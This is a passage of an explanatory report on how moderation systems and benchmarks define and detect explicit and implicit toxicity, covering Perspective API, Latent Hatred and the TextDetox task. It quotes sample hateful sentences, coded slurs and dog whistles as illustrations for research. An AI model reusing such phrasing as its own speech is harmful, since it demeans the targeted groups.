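# Explicit and Implicit Toxicity in the Scope of Content Moderation Systems

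## Toxicity and how moderation systems are tested for it

Content moderation means finding posts that break a website's rules and deciding what to do about them. Large platforms increasingly use software for the first check, and much of what it looks for is called toxicity, meaning the hostile, demeaning or abusive quality of a text. Toxicity can be explicit, as in a slur or a threat, or implicit, so that a reader has to infer it from words that are individually inoffensive. Researchers compare moderation systems by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled texts with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks cover only explicit toxicity. The clearest example is the TextDetox shared task of 2024 and 2025, a competition in rewriting toxic sentences. How much this restriction matters depends on what benchmark makers mean by toxicity and how their choices affect a system's score.

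### Toxicity, hate speech and abusive language

The best-known definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, the Google unit that built Perspective API, a free web service for scoring comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

Hate speech depends on the target. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) limits the term to speech against individuals or groups based on a protected characteristic, such as religion, and uses toxicity for rude or unreasonable language in general. Abusive language depends more on wording. *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) applies the term to profanity, disrespectful terms for people, and messages meant to humiliate or distress.

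Three mild examples show how toxicity, abusive language and hate speech differ. "The f***ing printer has jammed again" contains an obscenity aimed at nobody. It is abusive language if profanity alone is enough, but it is not hate speech and is unlikely to drive anyone out of a conversation. "Only an idiot would ask that" is toxic by Jigsaw's definition and abusive by most definitions, but it attacks no protected group. "With respect, this town would be happier if families of that faith settled elsewhere" is hate speech if the test is whether a protected group is the target, and a member of that faith might well leave the discussion. A definition of abuse based on offensive words would not cover it, because every word is polite.

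### From a score to an action

An automated moderation system usually combines a model that scores a post with a rule that turns the score into an action. The traditional model is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new texts into categories. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) describes how one such classifier, Perspective, worked at the time of the study. The software replaced each word of a comment with a long list of numbers representing its meaning, and a neural network then computed a score between 0 and 1. The score did not take the surrounding conversation into account.

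Such a score estimates how likely a reader is to find the comment toxic. It does not measure severity, so a crude but trivial insult can score higher than a grave threat in careful language. A score of 0.8 also does not mean that eight in ten readers would object, because Jigsaw scaled the scores against an artificial collection, half toxic and half not, and as Hartmann and colleagues point out, no real forum has that mix. Conversation AI, the research group behind Perspective, describes the score more modestly, as a rating of how similar a comment is to comments that people have called toxic.

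A threshold is the score at which the system acts. Coral, a commenting tool for news sites, sets it at 0.8 by default, according to the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* documentation. A commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to revise it. If the revised version still scores above 0.8, the tool withholds it until a human moderator accepts or rejects it. Large platforms have a wider range of actions. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* describes a model that predicts whether a post is, for example, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to human reviewers.

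The threshold is a policy choice. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would require "much higher confidence" before taking posts down (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*). If a platform raises the threshold without changing the model, it removes fewer innocent posts but misses more harmful ones.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are now taking over much of this work. They can judge a post against a policy written in ordinary prose, so whoever writes the policy also defines toxicity. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta was testing such tools. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June and was due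 to do a larger share by the end of the year. Meta (2026) says that the new systems can adapt to changing code words and slang, and that people will keep a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against account closures.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well this works for implicit hostility. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees complained in November 2026 that the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and takes down posts it should leave alone. The company replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10 percent more violations. Both could be right, because Meta's figures are averages, and a system can improve on average by getting better at the many easy cases while doing badly on posts whose meaning depends on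 context.

### How researchers build and score a benchmark

Averages like these are only as informative as the texts used to compute them. Benchmark makers collect texts, have people label them, and compare each system's classifications with those labels.

Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse in 36 languages and recorded how they were built. Toxic posts are a small part of most online discussion, so a random sample would yield mostly harmless text. The most common solution, used for 73 of the datasets, was to search for particular keywords or hashtags. Researchers also collected comments from pages likely to attract abuse (26 datasets) and posts by selected users (25), and many combined methods.

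Annotators, who may be trained students, experts or paid crowd workers, label texts according to a written guideline. For Perspective's first training data, at least ten crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", with eight examples to guide them, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. Such merging is normal, and in the survey by Wang and colleagues, disagreements were settled by simple majority in 48 datasets. In nine others, the texts on which annotators disagreed were discarded. Discarding them makes the labels cleaner, but ambiguous texts are the most likely to be removed, and implicit hostility is often ambiguous.

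Two numbers then summarise how a system did. Precision is the share of the texts flagged by the system that the annotators had labelled toxic. Recall is the share of the texts labelled toxic that the system flagged. If TP is the number of toxic texts it flagged, FP the number of harmless texts it flagged and FN the number of toxic texts it passed over, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

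A system with low precision wrongly flags a lot of harmless content, and one with low recall misses a lot of abuse. Lowering the threshold for flagging usually raises recall but lowers precision. Researchers often also report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high.

Atil and colleagues ran Perspective on 982 texts from their own dataset, TRuST. Annotators had labelled 47 percent of these texts toxic. With a threshold of 0.20, which had worked best on a separate batch, Perspective had a precision of 0.48 and a recall of 0.77. It caught about 360 of the 465 toxic texts but also flagged about 390 non-toxic ones. Flagging every text would have given a precision of 0.47, so a text that Perspective flagged was barely more likely to be toxic than one picked at random. RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model that the team had trained further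 on TRuST, had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.82.

These results do not show that Perspective is useless, because RoBERTa was trained on texts labelled under TRuST's definition of toxicity, while Perspective was trained under a different one. About 40 percent of the test texts also came from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset that focuses on implicit hate. Hartmann and colleagues point out that when a benchmark uses a different concept from the one a tool was built to measure, the result shows how closely the tool tracks the benchmark's concept but gives little evidence of how well it measures its own.

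### Where the scope is set

Precision and recall measure how well a system's output matches a benchmark's labels on that benchmark's texts. They can therefore fail to measure how well it detects implicit toxicity if researchers leave such toxicity out when they choose the texts or write the labeling guideline, and these two omissions have different consequences.

In a hypothetical forum with 100 toxic posts, 60 contain an insult or a slur and 40 contain no offensive word. A researcher who builds a benchmark by searching for offensive words will find only the 60. If a system catches 57 of those but would miss all of the other 40, its recall is 0.95 on the benchmark and 0.57 on the forum, and the published result would not show the difference.

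Now suppose that the researcher collects all 100 posts, but the guideline tells annotators to label a text toxic only if it contains an offensive word. The 40 implicitly toxic posts are then labeled harmless in the benchmark. The same system still has a recall of 0.95. A better system that catches the same 57 posts and also the 40 now looks worse, because each of the 40 counts as an error and its precision is 57 out of 97, or 0.59. Systems gain nothing by detecting implicit toxicity if the sample leaves it out, but they are penalized for detecting it if the guideline labels it harmless, and a model trained on those labels learns to treat it as harmless too.

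Keyword sampling need not have this effect, because a search for the name of a religion or a political hashtag will return polite hostility as well as crude hostility, and the 73 keyword-based datasets used many kinds of searches. Still, Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers' working notions of hate have overlooked covert forms of it, such as antisemitic conspiracy theories, which often contain no slurs.

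### Perspective API and its closure

Seven datasets in the survey selected texts using scores from an existing model, in some cases Perspective. The scope of these datasets therefore depends on what the model detects. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, which Jigsaw launched in 2017. Of these, 83 evaluated Perspective itself, 50 used it to measure toxicity in online debate, 29 used it to filter training text for language models, and 61 used it to help grade or test those models. When the same tool filters a model's training text and grades the finished model, it misses the same kinds of toxicity both times. Hartmann and colleagues list implicit hate speech among the things Perspective systematically misses.

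Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity also differs from the one its annotators used. Under the public definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make someone leave the discussion. The annotators' instructions joined these conditions with "or otherwise", so either was enough. Annotators could therefore label a cheerful obscenity toxic for its rudeness alone, even if it would offend nobody and so did not meet the public definition. In principle, they could also label polite hostility toxic if they judged that it would drive people away, but they saw each comment without the context that is often needed to recognize such hostility.

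Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. Other researchers used a later version to rescore the same texts in RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 of the openings went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

Perspective is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February and offers no help with migration, explaining that there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets so that researchers can still compare new tools with it. Perspective's definition of toxicity will outlast the service because Detoxify, the most used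 open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions.

### Disagreement over what toxicity is

Researchers have no common definition of toxicity that could replace Jigsaw's. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues examined in 2025, 23 (17 percent) had no definition of what they labelled, 71 used an earlier definition, and 41 (30 percent) used one written by their creators. Atil and colleagues found in the same year that researchers use some of the field's terms interchangeably, or treat one as a subcategory of another. Some researchers count any text with a swear word as toxic, which would include "you are f***ing beautiful". Atil and colleagues use toxicity as an umbrella term for hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment.

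Annotators can disagree about what is toxic even when they follow the same guideline. The six students who annotated TRuST went through three rounds of training, and their agreement on toxicity was 0.56 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance. Earlier datasets had reached between 0.46 and 0.64. Some of a system's apparent mistakes on a benchmark will therefore be cases on which careful people disagree.

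Researchers also disagree on how to solve this problem. Wang and colleagues doubt that a complete definition of hate speech is possible and ask dataset makers to document their assumptions instead. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Redefining Toxicity*, think that the field needs a better definition more than it needs bigger models, and propose one based on the stress that a message causes by breaking the norms of its setting. Documenting assumptions is easier, since a benchmark maker can state a scope without settling what toxicity is. But the choice of definition still affects which messages count as toxic, even when it is documented. Berezin and colleagues use a scheme from Herz and Molnár (2012) that sorts definitions by whether they are based on harm, hateful ideas, derogatory words or the dignity of the people concerned. They give "Women, back to the kitchen!" as an example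 against definitions based on derogatory words. It contains none, so such a definition misses it, while one based on dignity has an obvious reason to count it as toxic.

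## What makes toxicity explicit or implicit

Researchers mostly agree on the typical cases of implicit toxicity, such as sarcasm and coded slurs, but they define the term in at least three ways. "Women, back to the kitchen!" can be explicit or implicit depending on the definition, because it contains no offensive word but its meaning is obvious.

### Three definitions

The oldest of the three depends on how clear the abuse is to a reader. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, call abusive language explicit if it is "unambiguous in its potential to be abusive", as slurs usually are. Implicit abuse "does not immediately imply or denote abuse". Ambiguous terms, sarcasm or a lack of profanity may hide it, so a reader who does not know the context finds it hard to judge. They compare the distinction to the one between a word's denotation (its literal meaning) and its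 connotation (what a culture associates with it). They also warn against relying on particular words alone, because people sometimes use slurs casually or about themselves.

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) defines implicit hate speech by how it is expressed, as "coded or indirect language that disparages a person or group" because of a protected characteristic such as race or gender. It gives sarcasm, metaphor and circumlocution as examples. The definition covers only hate speech, so it excludes a sarcastic remark about a colleague's typing, which Waseem and colleagues count as implicit abuse.

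*MDIT-Bench* (Jin, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI models that take in both images and text, uses vocabulary to distinguish explicit from implicit toxicity. It defines implicit toxicity as toxicity that "does not rely on offensive language", such as swearing or insults, and may even sound positive. It adds a further type for toxicity that appears only when a reader combines a text with an image. For example, "Is the person in the picture suitable to be a leader?" is harmless beside a photograph of a baby, but may express a prejudice beside one of a woman.

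The three tests often give the same result, because a writer who avoids offensive words usually does so by being indirect, and outsiders often find indirect language unclear. But they can also give different results. A coded slur that every reader has learned to recognise is still coded, although its meaning is no longer hidden. A writer can also be direct without using offensive words.

### Who the abuse is about

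Waseem and colleagues combined their distinction with another one, between abuse directed at a particular person or entity and abuse of a whole group. They filled the resulting four-cell typology with examples from earlier research.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "You're a sad little f*ck" | Praise for a beauty contestant's "breathtaking" intelligence after a poor answer |
| General | Slurs against an ethnic group, or calls to kill its members | "Send them all back home" |

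Both implicit examples depend on information outside the text. Readers can recognize the praise as an insult only if they heard the contestant's answer, and "them" refers to an ethnic group that the sentence does not name.

The typology grew out of a practical problem. Researchers were studying cyberbullying, hate speech and offensive language as separate tasks, and their guidelines contradicted one another, so a message that one team labelled hate speech was merely offensive to another. Waseem and colleagues argue that most of the differences come down to these two distinctions. They expected annotators to find directed abuse easier to judge, since it has an identifiable victim. In one cyberbullying study annotators agreed 93 percent of the time, while studies of harassment, offensive language and hate speech reported kappa values between about 0.60 and 0.80. (Kappa, like Krippendorff's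 alpha, is corrected for chance, so it is not directly comparable with a plain percentage.)

They also expected that platforms would mostly want to find explicit abuse, while activists and journalists would have more reason to look for implicit abuse.

### From what is said to what is meant

Implicit toxicity relies on implicature, the philosopher H. P. Grice's term for something a speaker means by saying something else. Grice was the first to study this ordinary feature of conversation systematically. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." Her sentence does not mention the party, but Alan understands that she is not going.

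Alan infers that Barb means no, though he may not notice that he is making an inference. Her sentence does not literally answer his question, but he assumes that she is answering it, and he knows that people cannot usually work and attend a party at the same time. Grice called the assumption behind this inference the Cooperative Principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, Grice began from the observation that conversations are usually cooperative to some degree.

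Sarcasm works in the same way. Suppose someone deletes a team's shared files by mistake and a colleague writes, "Brilliant work, as ever." Readers can see that the praise is false and that the writer must know this, so they conclude that the writer means the opposite. They also infer from "as ever" that this was not the first mistake. A classifier that scores the comment on its own cannot draw these conclusions because it has no information about the deleted files.

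Grice's account also explains why the writer can deny the insult. An implicature of this kind is cancelable, meaning the speaker can withdraw it without contradiction. Barb could have added, "But I might be able to leave early," and Alan would no longer have taken her reply as a no. The same words can also carry a different implicature, or none, in another setting. "Brilliant work, as ever" is sincere when the work was good, so the colleague can insist that they meant it kindly. Someone who writes "Only an idiot would ask that" cannot deny the insult this way, because it is part of what "idiot" means.

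A coherent denial may still be hard to believe, depending on how likely the innocent reading was. Nobody who knew about the deleted files would accept the colleague's excuse, but a moderator who sees only the text is more likely to. ElSherief and colleagues cite research finding that extremist groups use coded language to encourage aggression and even terrorism while still being able to plausibly deny that they meant to.

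Conversational implicatures usually survive rewording too, because they depend on what a speaker says more than on how they word it. "Superb job, as always" would be the same insult as "Brilliant work, as ever". A list of forbidden words could not stop this insult, since a writer can always reword it.

### Forms of implicit toxicity

Sarcasm is the simplest form of implicit toxicity to describe, because the reader only has to reverse the literal meaning, but it is also one of the most dependent on context. *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian hate speech dataset, includes a post that appears to congratulate a man on his careful work as a key-maker and ends with "Well done!" Under the annotation guideline, the post counts as implicit hate because its tone is mocking.

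A euphemism refers to the same thing in milder words. Someone who wants to expel a group of families might speak of "helping them return home." Most readers can work out what this would involve, but it sounds kinder than it is.

Code words hide the target of a hostile statement. On some forums, users adopted product names for this purpose, writing "skypes" for Jews and "googles" for Black people. Waseem and colleagues describe these as euphemisms for slurs, but they do not soften the message, since a call for violence against "skypes" is still a call for violence. Code words also differ from conversational implicatures because their hostile meaning is tied to the particular word, and would disappear if the writer replaced "skypes" with "video calls".

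A dog whistle is a phrase that makes ordinary sense to the general public but carries an additional meaning for a particular group. ElSherief and colleagues gave their annotators a well-known explanation by Lee Atwater, a Republican political strategist in the United States. Atwater said that by 1968 politicians could no longer use a racial slur, so they talked about "forced busing" and "states' rights" instead, and later about tax cuts. Many people discuss these political subjects without any racial meaning, so a speaker can claim to mean the phrase literally. That is much harder with a code word, because a sentence about hating "skypes" makes little sense if taken literally.

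Other implicit remarks have no hidden vocabulary. An insinuated stereotype relies on a demeaning assumption about a group that the reader has to infer. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) gives the example "Someone of your background must find this task challenging". The sentence can sound sympathetic, but it makes sense only if people of that background are less capable.

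Dehumanising metaphors compare people to animals, disease or objects. Some are explicit insults, such as "Those people are vermin", and ElSherief and colleagues describe this kind of language as an early warning sign of genocide. The comparison is harder to notice when it is made with a verb or an ordinary noun, as in "they swarm into the district every summer".

Soft hate is an argument that sounds reasonable and leads the reader to exclude or blame a group. An example is "Neighbours here look after one another because they share a faith, and we should protect that." Each part might appeal to a well-meaning person, but together they imply that people of other faiths should live elsewhere. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026), in *SoftHateBench*, distinguish this from irony, euphemism and code, which they regard as disguised forms of hard hate. Soft hate instead gives reasons from which the reader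 draws the hostile conclusion.

These forms overlap. A euphemism such as "helping them return home" can become a dog whistle if one group uses it often enough, and a soft-hate argument may contain several euphemisms. The categories are most useful for identifying what a reader has to know. A reader needs to know the situation to understand sarcasm, a forum's vocabulary to understand a code word, and a society's prejudices to understand a stereotype.

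### Testing the definitions

The table compares how three definitions classify six mild sentences. Its columns apply the tests of Waseem, ElSherief and Jin and their colleagues, in that order, to show where the definitions disagree. The sentences about the printer and the idiot appeared earlier as examples of abusive language and toxicity. The sarcastic praise is a reply to a foolish question, and the offer to help comes from someone who wants to expel the families. The sentence about background is the stereotype above, here taken to refer to ethnicity, and the one about immigration comes from ElSherief and colleagues.

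| Sentence | Is the abuse clear without context? | Is the language coded or indirect? | Are there offensive words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The f***ing printer has jammed again." | Not abuse of anyone | Not hate speech | Explicit, if toxic at all |
| "Only an idiot would ask that." | Explicit | Not hate speech | Explicit |
| "Another brilliant question from you." | Implicit | Not hate speech | Implicit |
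| "We should help those families return home." | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit |
| "Someone of your background must find this task challenging." | Implicit | Implicit | Implicit |
| "All immigration of non-whites should be ended." | Explicit | Explicit by definition, implicit in the dataset | Implicit |

The euphemism and the stereotype are implicit under all three definitions. The definition in the middle column excludes the insult and the sarcastic praise only because neither attacks a protected group.

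The immigration sentence is difficult to classify because it contains no profanity, and Waseem and colleagues mention a lack of profanity as one of the things that can hide abuse. But the sentence names the group and says what should happen, so a reader needs no context to see that it is hostile. It is therefore explicit by their main test.

It is also neither coded nor indirect, so it should be explicit for ElSherief and colleagues as well, but they use it to illustrate an implicit category, threats and intimidation. They chose this category because research on hate speech already covers violent threats, and they wanted to include threats to people's rights and opportunities. That is a good reason to collect such sentences, but it does not make them indirect. The team's instructions to annotators probably explain the choice better. They defined implicit hate as an attack made "without relying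 on explicit keywords", which is a test of vocabulary, much like the one Jin and colleagues use.

Under the vocabulary test, the sentence is implicitly toxic because none of its words is offensive. Even this is somewhat doubtful, because Jin and colleagues include "easily identifiable discriminatory" language in their description of explicit toxicity, and this sentence is very easy to identify as discriminatory.

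### Offensive wording and hostile messages

The distinction between "explicit" and "implicit" conflates two questions. One is whether the wording is offensive, meaning it contains a slur, an insult or an obscenity. The other is whether the message is hostile, meaning the writer threatens, demeans or wants to exclude somebody. The printer complaint has offensive wording but no hostile message. "Only an idiot would ask that" has both. The other four sentences have a hostile message in inoffensive words. The one about immigration states that message directly, while readers have to infer it from the other three.

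The immigration sentence shows that toxicity can be obvious even when no word in the text is offensive. This conflicts with a common description of implicit toxicity, which is that readers must infer it because no word is offensive. The same difficulty arises in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which divides implicit hate speech into three categories by what a reader needs to know. One is for comments that require knowledge of a hidden target, and another is for comments that require missing context. The third, called shallow, is for comments whose intent is easy to see on the surface, such as "He only got the job because he is black," and it should be empty if implicit means hidden.

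Some researchers already treat whether language is explicit and whether it is hateful as separate questions. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), a study of commercial moderation tools, notes that hate speech does not always use explicit language and that explicit vocabulary is not always hateful. *SMARTER* (2025) reproduces a dataset's guideline, under which hate speech does not depend on "the presence of certain words" and annotators should consider how the words are used.

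Whether a word is offensive can depend on context. The Greek word αδελφή, for example, means "sister" or "nun" but is also a slur for gay men (*Explain the Flag*, 2026). To judge a text's message, readers have to know both the idea and what the writer thinks of it. *ToxiREX* (Schouten et al., 2026) therefore describes a toxic message as a statement about somebody combined with the writer's attitude to it, which may be a belief, a desire or an intention. A reporter who writes that a politician wants to end non-white immigration repeats the proposal without sharing the politician's desire for it.

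Some people would object that a proposal about immigration is a political opinion and should not count as toxic, even if it is unpleasant. This disagreement is about the message, and a moderation policy can settle it either way, but a benchmark based only on wording does not address it. For example, tasks like TextDetox limit their scope to offensive words, which excludes messages that are hard to interpret but also excludes hostile proposals that anyone can understand if they are written without offensive words.

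### How Latent Hatred was built

ElSherief and colleagues built their dataset to capture hateful messages that a search for offensive words would miss. In two earlier datasets, around 70 percent or more of the hateful posts contained swear words. To find a different kind of hate, the team collected tweets from accounts likely to post it. They started from a 2019 list of hate groups by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a US civil rights organisation, and picked the three most followed Twitter accounts for each of eight ideologies, including white nationalist, anti-Muslim, anti-immigrant and black separatist. These accounts provided 4.7 million tweets from 2015 to 2017.

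They kept tweets that contained words typical of each ideology. Then they removed every tweet that HateSonar, an existing classifier, labelled offensive, and every remaining tweet with a word from either of two lists of swear words and slurs. Only 3.2 percent of the hateful tweets in the finished dataset contain swear words, mostly because of this filtering, so the figure is not an estimate of how often hate groups swear.

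Three crowd workers saw only the text of each tweet and labelled it explicit hate, implicit hate or not hate. At least two agreed on 95.3 percent of the tweets, but all three agreed on 45.6 percent. The intraclass correlation, another measure of agreement, was 0.616, which the team describes as moderate. The majority vote labelled 933 tweets explicit hate, 4,909 implicit hate and 13,291 not hate.

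Surprisingly, the workers considered 933 tweets explicit even though the team had already removed those with listed offensive words. Some may have contained misspelt or unlisted slurs. Others were probably openly hostile in ordinary language, like the immigration sentence, which the instructions allowed for by mentioning "explicit hatred" alongside keywords. If so, annotators can tell open hostility from offensive vocabulary even when a guideline partly conflates the two.

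Sorting the implicit tweets into six categories proved too hard for crowd workers, who agreed less than 30 percent of the time in trials. Three trained research assistants did it instead. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.61 on one set of 150 tweets and 0.55 on another halfway through the work. On the second set it ranged from 0.66 for threats to 0.31 for irony. They also decided that about 15 percent of the 4,909 tweets the crowd had labeled implicit hate were not hateful, which left 4,153.

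Three of the categories were still very small, so the team trained a classifier on the labelled tweets to find more candidates, added examples from two other datasets, and had the assistants label the additions. The final total was 6,346 implicit examples. The last column of the table gives the share of each category that the team's best model in 2021 misclassified as harmless text.

| Category | What it covers | Before expansion | After | Missed |
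|---|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Presenting the majority as the real victim of racism | 1,455 | 1,538 | 29.6% |
| Incitement | Celebrating a group's power, or hateful groups and ideologies | 1,176 | 1,269 | 36.3% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Linking a group to crime or terrorism; denying historical atrocities | 1,032 | 1,133 | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | Implying that a group is lesser, including dehumanising language | 241 | 863 | 12.3% |
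| Irony | Sarcasm, humour and satire used to demean | 134 | 797 | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | Threats to people's safety, rights or opportunities | 57 | 666 | 5.5% |

Another 80 examples fitted none of the six. For every implicit example, two annotators wrote which group it was about and what it implied. For a tweet predicting that white people would soon not be a majority anywhere, an annotator gave the implied statement as "minorities want to take over the world". In Grice's terms, the annotators were writing out the implicatures. The paper reports 22,584 tweets in the full dataset, but later researchers report smaller versions, such as the 22,056 in *When to Invoke* (2026).

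### What models could detect

In 2021 ElSherief and colleagues tested how well several systems could separate implicit hate from harmless tweets. Perspective had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 0.61, for an F1 of 0.55, and HateSonar did worse, with an F1 of 0.44. Neither had been trained on the dataset, and both had been trained mainly on explicit examples. Simple classifiers trained on the dataset's word patterns reached 0.64. BERT, the language model RoBERTa was developed from, reached 0.69, or 0.70 with extra training examples made by machine translation. Choosing among the six categories was harder, and the best F1 averaged across them was 0.59.

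The three categories with the lowest miss rates in the table, which include irony and threats, are the three that the team had enlarged. The team acknowledges that examples found by a classifier may be easier for classifiers, and that examples from other datasets can contain telltale patterns. The low rates therefore may not mean that irony and threats are easier to detect than incitement. A model could have done well on irony by relying on such patterns rather than recognizing the irony.

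In a sample of 100 hateful tweets that the best model missed, 15 used coded symbols, another 15 used irony, and 19 combined ordinary words in a suspicious way, such as "I like him and he's white". A quarter depended on how the writer presented a group, as in "three Muslims convicted". That phrase could be a newspaper headline, so a reader would need to know who posted it and why before calling it hateful. The model also flagged harmless tweets because they mentioned Jews or Black people.

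Scores have risen only modestly since then. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, Brook and Markov (2025) gave the tweets to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, without training examples. It had an average F1 of 0.70 for separating hateful from harmless tweets, but only 0.26 for choosing the category. Their best system, a trained classifier that also received background notes written by Gemini, reached 0.75 and 0.53 on the same two tasks. In the 2026 experiments by Wang, Tao and colleagues, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.66, and the best of twelve methods reached 0.74.

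The teams used different splits of the data and somewhat different metrics, so these numbers are only roughly comparable. None comes from the leading models of late 2026, but better models may not get much closer to a perfect score. Brook and Markov found several tweets whose labels looked wrong or which had more than one valid interpretation.

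## How text detoxification benchmarks exclude implicit toxicity

ElSherief and colleagues excluded tweets containing listed swear words and slurs from their dataset. The TextDetox organisers did nearly the opposite. They collected sentences with offensive words, then removed those whose message would still be hostile without those words. Their competition involves rewriting sentences politely while keeping the meaning, which is often possible when a sentence is merely rude but impossible when its message is hostile.

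### The task

TextDetox is a shared task, a competition in which every team works on the same data and the organisers score the results. It ran in 2024 and 2025 as part of PAN, a series of text-analysis competitions held alongside the European conference CLEF. According to PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), systems must perform text detoxification, which means rewriting a toxic sentence as a non-toxic one while keeping as much of the main content as possible. The organisers point out that social networks usually just block toxic messages, and suggest offering a neutral version instead. In two of their examples, "delete the page and sh*t up" becomes "delete the page", and "what a chicken cr*p excuse for a reason" becomes "what a bad excuse for a reason".

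According to the TextDetox website, the project's first dataset, ParaDetox, dates to 2022 and contains more than 10,000 toxic English sentences with neutral rewrites. A Russian competition followed in the same year. *MultiParaDetox* (Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko, 2024) presents a general procedure for applying the ParaDetox method to other languages and tests it on Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish. The 2024 shared task covered English and these three languages, as well as German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Amharic. The 2025 edition added Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Each language has 600 test sentences, for a total of 5,400 in 2024 and 9,000 in 2025.

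The website lists no later edition, but the 2025 test set is still in use. CodaLab's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox 2025)* (2025) gives the competition's end date as "Never", and new teams can submit rewrites of the same sentences at any time.

ParaDetox also supplied the procedure for collecting data. One person rewrites a toxic sentence to make it non-toxic, or skips it if that is impossible. Other people check whether the rewrite means the same as the original and whether it is still offensive. Skipped sentences never reach the test set, which greatly narrows the scope of the benchmark.

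### What the rule excludes

The 2024 task page limits the competition to explicit toxicity, which it describes as obscene or rude vocabulary "where still there is meaningful neutral content present". It excludes implicit toxicity, such as sarcasm, passive aggressiveness, and "direct hate to some group where no neutral content can be found". The organisers say they excluded such texts because it is hard to rewrite them so that the intent becomes non-toxic.

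Direct hate is an odd entry in a list of implicit toxicity because, unlike sarcasm, it does not hide its hostility. But a system cannot make either one acceptable by removing an offensive part.

The table applies the rule to sentences from earlier sections. The organisers did not judge these sentences, so the verdicts are based on the wording of the rule.

| Sentence | Is there offensive wording to remove? | What would be left? | In scope? |
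|---|---|---|---|
| "The f***ing printer has jammed again." | Yes | A complaint about a printer | Yes |
| "Only an idiot would ask that." | Yes | Perhaps "The answer to that is obvious" | Doubtful |
| "Those people are vermin." | Yes | Nothing acceptable | No |
| "Another brilliant question from you." | No | The same sarcasm | No |
| "We should help those families return home." | No | The same euphemism | No |
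| "Someone of your background must find this task challenging." | No | The same stereotype | No |
| "All immigration of non-whites should be ended." | No | The same proposal | No |

The immigration sentence is openly hostile, and "Those people are vermin" is even blunter, but PAN's rule counts both as implicit, along with the sarcasm and the euphemism. Adding a swear word to the immigration sentence would not change that, because a system could remove the word and the proposal would remain.

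So the rule separates offensive wording that a system can remove from messages that are toxic in themselves. A sentence in scope must have offensive wording and, roughly, a message that is not hostile. The rule does not separate open hostility from hidden hostility, although the words "explicit" and "implicit" suggest it does.

The condition on the message is only rough because the organisers have described the scope in more than one way. *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy et al., 2024) includes sentences with vulgar or profane wording whose message "can be both neutral and toxic, but not hateful with direct insult". This is looser than the task page because the message may be toxic, but stricter because a direct insult to an individual seems to disqualify a sentence even if there is plenty of neutral content around it, which would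 exclude "Only an idiot would ask that".

In practice the organisers do accept some direct insults. The example at the top of the project website is "What the hell are you doing, you absolute idiot? Get out of my sight!", which becomes "What are you doing? Please leave." The original insults the person addressed, but it also contains a question and a request, which the rewrite keeps. A third description, in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024), the source of much of the 2024 data, may be closer to what the organisers meant. It excludes "deep insults" and hate towards individuals or groups, but does not define how deep an insult has to be.

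In the limitations section of the MultiParaDetox paper, Dementieva and colleagues suggest thinking of detoxification as paraphrasing "from the rude to neutral style". They explain that a neutral paraphrase can keep the message of a rude text if that message is harmless, but if the message itself is toxic, hardly any paraphrase can make the text harmless without changing its meaning. They conclude that sarcasm or racism would need a more sophisticated definition of the task.

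### How data collection enforced the rule

A vague written rule can still have clear effects if the people collecting the data apply it to each sentence. For most of the 2024 languages, the organisers reported how many candidate sentences they started with and how many of them annotators could detoxify. The figures for Russian, Ukrainian and Spanish are in the MultiParaDetox paper, and the others are in Dementieva and colleagues' paper on the nine-language data.

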